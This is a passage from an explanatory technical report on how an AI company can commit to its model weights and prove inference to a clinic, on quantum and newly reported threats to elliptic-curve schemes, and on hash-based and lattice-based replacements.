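If someone discovers that G₂ = 5 · G₁, then the weights (7, 2) and (12, 1) give the same commitment with the same r, because both add up to 17 · G₁. If the company also knows how H relates to G₁, it can choose any weights and adjust r so that the commitment equals C. It could then publish a commitment to the March model and prove answers from the old model against it.

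A large quantum computer could find these relations using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. It could also recover the secret numbers behind the trusted setups of Groth16 and KZG, and anyone who had them could forge proofs. The weights in C would stay hidden, because every possible set of weights matches C for some r. Proofs that the clinic checked before such a computer existed would remain good evidence if the clinic could show when it received them.

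In early December 2026, governments pressed harder to replace this kind of cryptography. Three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, though these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later, a British official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

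Outside experts disagree about what this means. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from the US guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, including Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less confident, because older guidance already recommended the same alternatives. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

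Eisenhofer and colleagues' unlearning proofs use ristretto255, which is built on Curve25519. If Valsorda is right, those proofs could become unreliable well before anyone has a large quantum computer. He doesn't mention BLS12-381, however.

The official timetable gives US agencies until 2030 to replace key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, now urges organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the change and remains confident in its new standards. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which sets out NIST's transition plan and was published in October, covers signatures and key exchange. The company could use the new signatures for its version log, but they cannot replace a commitment to a model or a proof of inference, so it has to choose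 replacements for those itself.

### Hash-based commitments

The most cautious replacement relies only on hash functions. Quantum computers are much less effective against these, and a longer hash offsets their remaining advantage.

To make such a commitment, the company first expands the weights into a longer list. The weights 3 and 5, for instance, become the polynomial 3 + 5T, whose values at T = 0 to 7 are 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38. The company puts these values in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. If it later uses the weights 3 and 6, the list begins 3, 9, 15 and matches the original only in the first place, so one random check would expose the change with probability 7/8. Further checks show that the list comes from a polynomial of low enough degree, and random numbers added to the tree keep the weights hidden.

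The main drawback is a larger proof. For 15 million weights, the list could have 2²⁶ entries, so opening one takes 26 hashes, or 832 bytes. The further checks use a series of trees, each half the size of the one before, and the total comes to about 11 kilobytes per random check. A hundred checks therefore take about 1.1 megabytes before any compression, compared with 341 kilobytes for the whole zkCNN proof. Shang and colleagues note that proofs of this kind, known as STARKs, are larger than those based on KZG. They mention inner-product arguments as another way to avoid a trusted setup, but the usual versions still depend on elliptic curves.

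zkCNN would be fairly easy to convert, because its sumchecks don't depend on the curve. The company could keep them and replace only the polynomial commitment, which accounts for about a third of the proving time. Groth16 uses elliptic curves throughout, so a company that relies on it would need a different proof system.

Lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main new standards, can also serve as the basis for commitments. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that a new quantum attack on some lattices falls far short of breaking those standards. The panel also concludes that researchers will probably improve the attack. It recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that operators can replace any one scheme quickly.

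The company can follow this advice before it changes its proof system. For each new version, it can add a 32-byte hash-based root to the log entry, next to the elliptic-curve commitment, and publish a linking proof that both contain the same weights. It has to make that proof while the curve is still secure. If the curve is broken later, the clinic can reject proofs that depend on it and require new ones against the hash-based root.
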